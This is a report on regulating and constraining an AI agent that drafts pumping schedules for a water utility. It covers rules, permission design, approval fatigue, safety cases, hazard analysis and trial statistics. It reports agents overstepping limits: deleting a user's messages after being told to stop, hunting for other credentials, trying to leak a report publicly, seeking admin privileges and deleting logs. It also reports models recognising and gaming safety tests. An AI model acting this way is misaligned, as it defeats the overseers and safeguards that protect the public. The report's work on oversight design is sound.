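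For control, the agencies advise operators to limit what AI does without a person involved and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation. They prefer sending data from the operational technology (OT) network to the AI system over giving the AI system access to that network. They also advise operators to consider whether an established technology would meet the need before buying a newer, more complicated one, the same test that favoured the optimiser.

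The agencies' advice concerns safety decisions, not all AI in OT, and choosing the cheaper of two pumps may not affect safety. But the water utility's agent also has to keep the pressure within limits, and low pressure can endanger people. We would treat the lower pressure limit and the minimum tank level as safety decisions and keep them out of a language model's control.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary too. It covers the security of AI systems in general and does not bar agents from infrastructure. Such guidance can still matter after an accident, because a regulator, insurer or court may ask why an operator ignored it.

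### Binding rules in the United States

Congress has not agreed on a general AI law, so state laws and general statutes govern AI instead, as Roll Call reported in July 2026. Most binding rules that affect an agent in infrastructure regulate the sector or the equipment and do not mention agents.

Electricity has the most developed set of rules. NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards are mandatory for owners and operators of the high-voltage grid once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They cover a computer system if its failure or misuse could affect the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. Because this test is based on function and access, it would cover an agent that can open a substation's breakers, but usually not a planning agent on the office network.

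The standards fit agents awkwardly. Before a person gets electronic access to the more important systems, the utility has to train them and check the past seven years of their background, which makes no sense for software. The configuration rules, which fit better, require the utility to authorise and record changes to the software on those systems, so an agent that wrote and installed its own scripts could put the utility in breach every time it changed its method. This could restrict an open-ended agent more than many rules written for AI.

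NERC's standards don't apply to water systems. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess the risks to their operations, including their automated systems, every five years and certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they have done so. Under the law, utilities largely decide for themselves how to address the risks they find. In 2023 the EPA tried to make states check water systems' cybersecurity during routine inspections, but it withdrew the requirement after several states and industry groups challenged it in court.

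The EPA's 1999 guidelines for certifying operators are older but may matter more. States must follow them to keep all of their federal water funding, and they require certification for staff who make decisions about water quality or quantity that affect public health. An agent can't hold a certificate, but a vendor could argue that automatic controllers don't hold one either and that a certified operator remains in charge of the system. That argument is convincing for a controller whose settings the operator chose, but much weaker for an agent that chooses its own methods while the operator is asleep. A utility should ask its state regulator before relying on it.

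The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. AI that controls safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure, such as dams and power grids, is presumed to be high-impact. An agency that can't meet the requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum doesn't bind private or city utilities.

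Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) works partly in the opposite direction. Any restriction that the state's government places on the private use of computing for lawful purposes must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A ban on agents in every kind of infrastructure, including stadiums, would be hard to defend under that test, but a ban limited to chemical dosing might pass. The Act also requires anyone who lets a critical AI system control critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy that takes account of recognised frameworks. Its limits on restrictions apply to the government, so a private utility in Montana can still refuse to use an agent.

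### Binding rules in the European Union

The EU AI Act is the clearest example of a restriction by function. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic, and in critical digital infrastructure. These systems are allowed, but the provider has to manage risks, keep technical documentation, design the system for logging and human oversight, and show that it is accurate and robust. For infrastructure, the provider can normally carry out the conformity assessment itself. The operator has to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

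These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and the Act's other listed uses (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). The original Act also exempted systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly, but it required systems for public authorities to comply by 2030. A utility that installs an agent in 2027 should therefore not assume that the law will eventually make it safer.

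Whether the Act covers an agent that runs pumps depends on the meaning of "safety component". The definition includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, which fits a pump controller well. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it and "are not necessary in order for the system to function", and gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. A vendor could argue that an agent running the pumps is necessary and therefore isn't a safety component. On that reading, the Act would oddly cover software that monitors the pressure but not software that controls it. The definition carries more legal weight than the introductory text, so a cautious utility would plan for the high-risk duties.

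A utility can also become the provider without meaning to. If it buys a general-purpose office agent and gives the agent a high-risk purpose, such as controlling the pressure in a water network, the provider's duties pass to the utility. The Act exempts some systems that only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task. This exemption might cover an agent that collects weather warnings for the control room.

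The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether someone qualifies for essential benefits. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated means. Medium-sized and large drinking-water suppliers must meet cybersecurity requirements under the EU's NIS2 directive, including for software they buy.

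### Proposals in Congress

The Stop Rogue AI Act is the proposal most directly about agents in an organisation's own network. It would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding, verifying, monitoring and controlling agents. Under the standards described in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a release from Josh Gottheimer's office, organisations would keep a continuous inventory of their agents, verify who built and operates each one, detect agents that go beyond their approved limits, and be able to revoke an agent's access at any time.

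NIST would have a year after enactment to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Federal agencies and contractors would have to build the safeguards into how they buy and use agents, but a city water utility with no federal contracts could ignore the standards.

The bill's co-sponsor, Mike Lawler, argued that a pause in AI development "does not inventory the agents already on a hospital network or a utility system", as quoted in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*. He has a point, since a utility can't restrict an agent it doesn't know about. But after managers learned from an inventory that an agent was connected to the pumps, they would still have to decide whether it should be.

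Accounts of the bill's progress conflict. Gottheimer's office announced its introduction on 9 September, but a week later WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it among bills not yet formally introduced. We found no report of a vote on it before or after the November elections. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

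Other proposals use different criteria:

- The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a permanent ban on developing or deploying "superintelligence", which they define partly as matching or exceeding human cognitive abilities. This is a capability limit, and the definition is so broad that its effect would depend on how somebody tested for it.
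- The China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese-developed AI off federal systems, according to New Jersey 101.5. A model's country of origin says nothing about how much an agent decides for itself.
- A bill from Senator Mark Warner would have the Federal Trade Commission create independent bodies to vet companies that sell agents, Axios reports.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to be able to shut them down.

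None of these has become law, as far as we could establish, and none would specifically bar an open-ended agent from a water system or a power grid.

### What the rules mean for the water utility

We found no binding rule in the United States or the European Union that bans open-ended agents from infrastructure outright. The closest is the advice against letting language models make safety decisions in OT, which is voluntary. The managers' decision therefore depends mostly on their own judgement, but the rules treat the two versions of the proposal very differently.

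| Rule | Status | If the agent drafts schedules | If the agent commands pumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agencies' guidance on agents | Voluntary | Acceptable if operators check each draft | Outside the advice, because the task isn't low-risk |
| Nine agencies' principles for OT | Voluntary | Acceptable if it works on exported data | Conflicts with the advice on safety decisions and human involvement |
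| US operator certification | Binding through the states | A certified operator makes the decision | The state regulator may object |
| US risk assessment for water systems | Binding | The assessment should mention it | The assessment should treat it as part of the control system |
| NERC standards | Binding for the high-voltage grid | Do not apply to water | Do not apply to water |
| EU AI Act | Binding, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Probably not high-risk | Probably high-risk |
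| Stop Rogue AI Act | Proposed | Voluntary inventory | Voluntary inventory |

In New York, the utility would also have had to list the agent in the inventory that the state's Public Service Commission ordered in September. In Montana, the utility would need a risk management policy if the agent controlled the pumps.

The managers could write their own rule in four sentences. The agent may draft the next day's pumping schedule and suggest changes to it, using data the control network sends out. It may not send a command to any controller, change a pressure or tank limit, or run programs it has written. It must stop after 200 tool calls and hand over whatever it has finished. A new model, tool or task requires fresh approval from the managers.

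The figure of 200 is arbitrary, and the managers should adjust it once they have seen how many calls a normal draft needs. An outsider could check the other limits by reading the logs and trying the forbidden commands. The rule would also keep the utility within both sets of official advice and avoid most of the legal doubts, but the response would be slower when a pump fails at night.

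## Limiting access and requiring human approval

The managers' rule has no effect until an engineer builds it into the agent's accounts, network connections and harness. An agent can disregard its prompt, so pasting the four sentences there isn't enough, though it would be quicker. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to.

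A model may not follow an instruction in its prompt. It may misread the instruction, give more weight to its goal, or lose the instruction when the harness shortens a long record. A limit outside the model doesn't depend on the model following instructions. If the harness has no tool that can start a pump, the pump stays off even when the model writes a command to start it. Instructions are still worth writing, because an agent that follows them will run into the limits less often. But if breaking part of the rule could hurt somebody, the managers need a limit that enforces that part.

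### From a rule to working limits

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe most of the measures a utility needs. Human approval should come last, because every earlier measure reduces the number of decisions people have to make.

The agent first needs its own account, with keys that no person or other agent shares. If it worked under an engineer's login, the utility couldn't tell from the logs which of them had done what, or cut off the agent without locking out the engineer. The agencies advise organisations to keep a register of approved agents, refuse any agent or key that isn't on it, and issue credentials that expire when the job is done. But a narrow account protects little if the agent can find a broader one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's coding agent, describes an agent that got a login error partway through a task and began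 searching configuration files for other credentials. Engineers should therefore remove passwords from every file the agent can read.

Next, the engineers list the tools and actions the agent may use. The list should start empty, and each entry should specify the permitted inputs. An entry for querying a database, for example, might let the agent read only four named tables. This follows the principle of least privilege, which is to give a user or program only the access its task needs. A government department could let a benefits agent open only the current claimant's file, and only until the case closes. The engineers must also check what each tool can actually do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

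Hard limits then restrict the values an action can have. At the water utility, the software that loads a pumping schedule could reject any schedule that would take a tank below its minimum level. The check should run in fixed code that the agent can't edit, and should be repeated every time the software loads a schedule. The agencies warn about systems that check permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated permission. The utility could have the same problem without an attacker if a repair crew closed a valve and made a schedule that was safe at 3 p.m. unsafe by 5 p.m.

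The agent should also have no route to equipment it doesn't need. The control network can send a copy of its readings to the office side through a data diode, a device that physically carries data in only one direction. The agencies also suggest assigning reading, coordinating and acting to separate agents so that no single agent can do everything, though at this utility an operator fills the acting role.

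The harness should write its log to a computer where the agent can't change anything. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an organisation gives an agent broad access so that it can install software updates. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agencies recommend holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it, and comparing agents' own reports with system logs. The utility's pump controllers can supply an independent record, which would reveal commands missing from the agent's log. Logs are of little use if nobody reads them, and the agencies admit that agents' logs can be so long and repetitive that it is hard to find anything in them.

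Approval points come last. The agencies say the system's designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which actions need approval. The request should describe the action's effect, such as "station 12 will stop for six hours and its tank will fall to 3.4 metres", instead of showing a line of code. Approval should apply only to the exact version the operator saw, and should expire. If nobody answers, the harness should treat that as a refusal and leave the existing schedule in place.

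Operators also need a way to specify how much a refusal covers. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend letting people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Otherwise, if an operator refuses a request to shut station 12, the agent might next ask to close the valve beside it.

### When permitted actions add up to harm

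Suppose the managers let the agent lower a station's target pressure by up to 5% at a time without asking. Ten such changes would leave

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

of the original pressure, a cut of 40%, although every change was within its permission. The harness can prevent this by measuring the total change from a value that engineers have fixed, and by refusing anything more than 5% below it.

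Other combinations are harder to express as a number. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An organisation might reasonably allow an agent to read internal reports and to post code on a public site, but together those permissions let it leak the reports. An agent that reads the water network's plans should therefore be unable to send anything outside the utility without approval.

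Engineers won't think of every bad combination in advance, so they also need general limits that work without knowing what the agent is trying to do:

- **Time.** Shavit and colleagues suggest making agents "time out" periodically until a person reviews and reauthorises them. The water utility's agent could lose its access every evening once it had delivered the next day's schedule.
- **Budget.** The managers' cap of 200 tool calls needs matching limits on computing and money, because a single call can start a long or expensive job.
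- **Delegation.** If every sub-agent received its own allowance of 200 calls, an agent that started ten of them would have 2,200 calls between them. Sub-agents should draw on the first agent's allowance and have no permission that it lacks. The agencies also want delegated authority to expire and the system to record who granted it.
- **Its own privileges.** An agent that can widen its own access can remove all the other limits, so the agencies would prohibit this outright. Anthropic reports that an agent whose job was to set up read-only access to billing data reached for a role with full administrative control.

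These limits restrict how much an agent can do before someone looks at its work. They don't make a sequence of actions safe, because a harmful sequence can be short and use few resources.

### The water utility's permission table

The managers can now turn their rule into a table that an engineer can build and an auditor can test.

| Permission | What it covers | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Copies of pressure, tank and pump readings; weather warnings; electricity prices; repair notes | A read-only account and the one-way link from the control network |
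| Propose | Tomorrow's pumping schedule, changes to it, and repairs | Drafts go to a folder that no controller reads |
| Do alone | Run the approved forecasting tool, save drafts, alert the control room | The harness's list of tools, with a cap on alerts |
| Do with approval | Open a repair order; email a contractor or the electricity supplier | The harness holds the request until a named operator releases it |
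| Never do | Command a controller, change a pressure or tank limit, reach the dosing system, run its own programs, start sub-agents, or alter logs and permissions | No tool, password or network route exists |

An agent's emails need approval because an agent that can't start a pump could still ask an engineer by email to start it. Shavit and colleagues raise a similar concern, that an agent might persuade someone else to take an action the agent isn't allowed to take.

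The last row means that operators can't approve those actions either. If they could let the agent command a pump as a one-time exception, a tired operator would eventually do so. An operator who agrees with the agent's schedule has to load it into the control system herself, and the fixed checks apply to her too.

### How much people can review

If the managers had chosen an agent that commands the pumps, they might have planned to rely on approval for every action. An agent that proposed a change at each of the 40 stations every half hour would make 1,920 proposals a day, or about 2,000. At one minute each, reviewing them would take

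$$2{,}000 \times 1 \text{ minute} \approx 33 \text{ hours}$$

every day. That is full-time work for five people, who would do nothing else. If only 40 high-consequence proposals a day needed approval, such as stopping a station or using the water reserved for fires, the review would take 40 minutes.

Reviewers also make mistakes. If they examine $N$ proposals, a share $h$ of which are harmful, and miss a share $m$ of the harmful ones, the number that pass is

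$$N \times h \times m.$$

Suppose 1% of the 2,000 daily proposals are harmful, or 20 a day, and reviewers miss one in five. Then four harmful proposals pass every day, or 1,460 a year. If two of those 20 are among the 40 high-consequence proposals, and reviewers again miss one in five, then one harmful high-consequence proposal passes every two and a half days on average.

The other 18 harmful proposals now take effect without review, so the shorter list is safer only if the hard limits prevent those 18 from doing lasting damage, for example by keeping every pressure and tank level within a safe range. Shavit and colleagues make the related point that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval.

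A second reviewer would cut the share of harmful proposals that get through from one in five to one in 25, if the two reviewers made mistakes independently. The utility would then miss a harmful high-consequence proposal about once every 12 days. But two operators who read the same agent-written summary will both miss whatever it omits.

Reviewers are also likely to miss a larger share of harmful proposals as their workload grows. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human attention as limited and concludes that sending more actions to people can make a system less safe, though it did not study real reviewers. For example, reviewers who are so overloaded that they catch only 5% of the 20 harmful proposals stop one a day. If they catch 80% of the two harmful proposals on the short list, they stop an average of 1.6 a day, and those are the more dangerous ones.

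### What studies of human reviewers found

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. An approval screen that lets reviewers approve an action with one click but makes them fill in a long form to reject it would have the same effect.

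People who receive many approval requests also tend to stop reading them closely, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the utility's reviewers missed harmful proposals at the overall rate of 86.4%, about 17 of the 20 would pass each day instead of four.

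There are good reasons not to apply that figure directly to a control room. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was promoting an automated check as a replacement for manual approval. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of requests in ordinary work, but that rate alone doesn't show that they review carelessly, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97 of every 100 requests were harmless.

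Yan's study was not tied to a product, and its result was less extreme. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action let through 96 of the 238 actions that went beyond the request, or 40%. Some of these were fairly innocent, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. Excluding that call, they still let through 32%, and some people let the agent read private messages.

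Another group in Yan's study wrote standing rules before the day began and did worse, letting through 60%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an action outside its task, they approved it two-thirds of the time. The water utility would repeat this mistake if its managers put every difficult action in the approval row to avoid deciding whether to allow it.

The errors in these two studies were visible in the request itself. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested errors that reviewers had to look for. In the study, 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of 71 of these faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that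 the work was correct at four or five out of five, so asking operators whether they are sure would reveal very little.

The time participants spent on a task was a better sign of success than their confidence. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. At that pace, one minute per proposal is optimistic for anything subtle. Skill in the subject also mattered. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. The utility should therefore choose reviewers who understand pumps, and shouldn't assume that people who use agents every day will be good at checking them.

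A visible failure made people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden fault came immediately after a task the agent had obviously failed, participants fixed the fault in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the results suggest that operators at a utility could miss faults if its agent is usually right, because they will have few recent failures to keep them alert.

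Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the damage is also gradual. People who stop doing a job lose the skill they need to check it, an effect the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that organisations rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and take steps to preserve their skills. For example, the water utility's operators could write the schedule themselves one day a week to stay in practice.

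None of these studies observed operators in a control room. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks. Trained operators who will have to deal with a burst main may well do better than paid testers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also cites three systems that performed better with people involved than on their own. In Yan's study, the people who approved every action stopped about 60% of the overreach and still let 94% of the necessary actions through. Approval is useful but misses some overreach, and a utility should measure how much its own approval process misses.

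*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing agents in drug development, also treats human review as a control that needs testing. Each month, the utility could plant a few faulty schedules among the real ones, block them in the harness so that nobody can load them, and count how many the operators catch. This would measure the miss rate and might also keep the operators alert.

Having operators review a whole plan instead of many single actions would also help. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. This suggests that people read plans more critically, although a rejection doesn't prove that somebody found an error. The utility's agent already works this way, giving the operators one schedule a day.

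### Widening and narrowing an agent's authority

Graduated autonomy means giving an agent more independence in stages and taking it away if the results are bad. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend starting with limited access and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or roll back that access.

For the water utility, the agent could begin by writing schedules for past days, which engineers would compare with what happened. It could then draft the next day's schedule for the operators to edit, which is the most the managers' rule currently allows. A later stage might let the harness automatically apply the agent's changes, within a narrow range, at three stations with large tanks. Under the rule, this would be a new task and need fresh approval. The savings would also have to justify the added risk, which the earlier comparison with an optimiser suggests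 is unlikely.

The managers should widen the agent's authority only on the basis of results from the same task, with the same model, tools and access. Those results should cover some difficult conditions, such as a storm or a failed pump, because the managers can't learn much from a quiet summer about how the agent handles either. They should also loosen only one limit at a time. If they add stations and remove an approval point in the same week, they won't know which change caused a problem.

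A high approval rate does not justify expanding what an agent is allowed to do. As *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) observes, if a system records only whether the reviewer accepted or rejected the work, nobody can tell whether the reviewer checked it carefully. The log should at least show how long the operator had the schedule open and which readings she looked at. Results from the planted errors would be better evidence.

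Narrowing an agent's authority should be faster than widening it, and partly automatic. The agencies recommend rules that restrict an agent's permissions as soon as it behaves unexpectedly. At the utility, the triggers could include an attempt at a forbidden action, a gap in the log, a new version of the model, or a month in which operators missed most of the planted errors. A cut in control-room staff should also be a trigger, since the approval points depend on those people. Narrowing should be faster because the utility may pay only a little more for electricity for a few days if it restricts the agent needlessly, while widening the agent's authority without good reason could lead to a broken water main.

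### Whether convenience will widen it anyway

Critics of graduated autonomy doubt that evidence will decide how much autonomy agents get. Approving requests is tedious, the agent is usually right, and each exception saves time immediately. Experience with coding agents supports this doubt. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rules to let certain commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules covered programs that can run any code, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that in 80 of them the agent's actions had been approved automatically. Some users had turned off all approval requests because they would otherwise have had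 to answer hundreds in a session.

Software can make this worse if it learns from what people approve. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and shouldn't count as a lasting preference.

A vendor can also change the default for many users at once. In August 2026, Anthropic made its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. The check had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers, but this evidence came from the vendor and concerned coding. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, the check missed 17%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. A utility should specify the approval setting in its own configuration, so that a vendor's update can't change it.

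A utility can resist pressure to loosen controls for convenience in other ways too. The most effective is probably to ask for fewer approvals, because people who receive 40 sensible requests have less reason to switch off the approval requirement than people who receive 2,000. The person who signs a new permission should not be the one whose time it saves. Every permission should also have an expiry date, so that the agent returns to its narrower role unless someone decides, based on evidence, to renew the permission.

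## Deciding what evidence is enough

The permission table sets limits on what the water utility's agent can do, but the managers still don't know whether those limits hold or whether the agent's schedules are good enough to use. The vendor might point to a year without incidents at other utilities. How much that means depends on how many schedules the agent wrote, in what weather, and whether anyone would have noticed a bad one. Before the trials start, the managers should write down what evidence would satisfy them, because once they have paid for a trial they will be tempted to accept whatever results it produced.

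### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required them for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. A safety case first describes the use, including the task, the model and its tools, the staff on shift and the expected weather. It then makes a main claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. It also lists the assumptions and the findings that would prove the claim wrong. The water utility's main claim could be that customers and firefighters are no more likely to run short of water with the agent's draft schedules than with the operators' own.

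*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several arguments a developer can make about an AI system, including that it is incapable of causing the harm, that outside controls would prevent the harm, and that the system behaves well even where it could do harm. The case for an agent that only drafts schedules can rest mainly on controls, which an engineer can test directly. The case for an agent that commands the pumps all night also depends on the agent behaving well, which is much harder to show.

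People who write a safety case want it to succeed, so someone else has to look for its faults. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who wrote its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. The company hired as independent adviser had not read the manufacturer's reports. At the water utility, the reviewer should be someone who didn't choose the agent, can read its logs, can order more tests and has the authority to refuse approval. Few people understand both pumps and language models, so the managers will probably need two reviewers.

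The case should also name the person who can withdraw approval. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used AI companies' published safety frameworks and the law to reconstruct how a typical developer governs its own agents. They found a named role that can widen an AI system's deployment, but none that can narrow it.

### A hazard analysis of one command

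The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for AI agents. STPA starts from a harmful outcome and works back to the commands that could cause it. Older methods, such as fault trees, are used to look for broken parts, while STPA can also identify how an accident could happen when every part works. According to Carlucci and colleagues, STPA also suits AI systems that escape control because there is no accepted way to divide such an event into steps with known probabilities, and no record of catastrophes from which to estimate those probabilities.

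Take the command "stop the pump at station 12". The utility's agent can't send it, but it can write it into a draft that an operator then loads. The harmful outcome is that firefighters open a hydrant and get too little water. It becomes possible when the station's tank falls below 3 metres, the level that the utility reserves for fires. STPA then considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

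- The schedule stops the pump when the tank is already low.
- The schedule fails to stop the pump when a main has burst just beyond the station, so the water pours into the street.
- The schedule stops the pump at the wrong time, such as 4 p.m., when the tank won't be full until 6 p.m.
- The schedule keeps the pump off for too long, such as six hours when the tank holds enough for four.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that errors in timing and duration could be particularly hard to manage, because people and AI systems can work at very different speeds. A daily schedule reduces this problem by giving the operators hours to check a draft.

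The analyst next lists the conditions that could produce each unsafe command. If a pump stays off too long, the level sensor might be stuck at 6 metres, or the agent might be working from an old copy of the readings. The agent might have overlooked a heatwave warning, and the operator might have approved the draft without checking the forecast. The pump could also stay off too long without any failure, if the draft was right at 3 p.m. but a large fire started at 7 p.m.

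A better agent wouldn't prevent the last of these, so the requirement has to hold whatever the agent writes: the pump must restart before the tank reaches 3 metres. If the tank can fall by at most 1 metre an hour with the pump off, and a restart takes a quarter of an hour, the restart level must be at least

$$3 + 1 \times 0.25 = 3.25 \text{ metres}.$$

A float switch wired to the station's own controller can enforce this even if the main sensor is stuck. The analysis also shows that somebody has to test the assumption that the pump can deliver water at least as fast as a fire uses it.

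STPA produces requirements but doesn't estimate probabilities. Its results also depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would plausibly find different hazards, and present their own findings as one defensible application of the method. The utility could ask an operator and a control engineer to analyse the same command separately, then compare the hazards they find.

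### What failure-free trials can prove

Suppose the utility runs $n$ trials of the agent and nothing goes wrong. If the agent's true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

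After 100 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as 3%. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the utility needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If it counts each station on each day as one trial, 40 stations will complete 30,000 trials in 750 days. If one trial fails, the utility will need about 47,000 in total.

This is also a modest target. The utility has 14,600 station-days a year, so one failure per 10,000 station-days would still mean about three failures every two years.

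The 750 days assume that the stations fail independently, but one agent plans for all 40. If it misreads the weather, it may misjudge every tank on the same afternoon, which would be a common-cause failure. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for related observations, dividing the number of trials by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of stations and $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. With 40 stations and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 4.9 and the trial takes about ten years. If the stations always fail together, each day counts as a single trial and the utility needs 82 years.

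The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the agent will work. If storms come on 1% of days, 750 days will include about seven or eight stormy days, or roughly 300 station-days. Even if the agent never failed on those days, the upper bound on its failure rate in storms would be 3 in 300, or 1%. The managers would therefore know less about how the agent performs in storms than in ordinary weather, even though storms are when they most need the tanks to be full.

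### The targets in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the main international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as shutting down a boiler before it explodes. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that runs continuously or is needed more than once a year, each level limits the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The last column applies the 3/n calculation to the least demanding rate in each level.

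| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free running needed at 40 independent stations |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 10 months |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 8.6 years |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 86 years |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 856 years |

If every failure were dangerous, a rate of 1 in 10,000 a day would be about 4 in a million an hour, which is in the range for SIL 1, the lowest level. So two years of perfect trials would be enough only for SIL 1, even on the generous assumption of independence.

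Engineers reach the higher levels by building the safety function from simple parts with known failure rates, keeping its logic small enough to check, and following strict rules for writing and changing the software, rather than by waiting 86 years. They can do little of this with an open-ended agent, because its method isn't fixed and nobody can read its logic from the model's parameters. The 2010 edition of the standard lists using artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above.

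The utility can still meet the standard, because the float switch can perform the safety function instead of the agent. IEC 61508 rates a rarely needed device by its chance of failing when called on, which must be below 1 in 10 at SIL 1. Suppose an unsafe stop gets past the operators once a year at a given station, and the float switch fails to restart the pump one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the tank falls below its reserve once in 100 years. Showing that the switch works 99 times in 100 takes about 300 failure-free tests, or eight at each of the 40 stations if they all have the same switch, which a technician could finish in a few weeks. The utility would also need to check that the failures are independent, since a storm that ruins the agent's forecast may also cut the power to the pump.

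### How an open-ended agent breaks the assumptions

The 3/n calculation is valid only if the system in the trial is the same one the utility will use. A pump controller stays the same until an engineer changes it, but an agent can adopt a new plan on day 751 because its notes or the network have changed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that existing evaluations of agents can be sensitive to minor changes in wording, vary by scenario and only partly reflect real conditions. They conclude that these gaps can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". Engineers can deal with changing conditions for most equipment by testing it under more of them, but testing a language model may itself change the result.

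### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether each of 746 records came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real-use record, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored highest in its family. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted.

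*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness (the ability to recognize when they are being tested) to nearly the American level within a few months.

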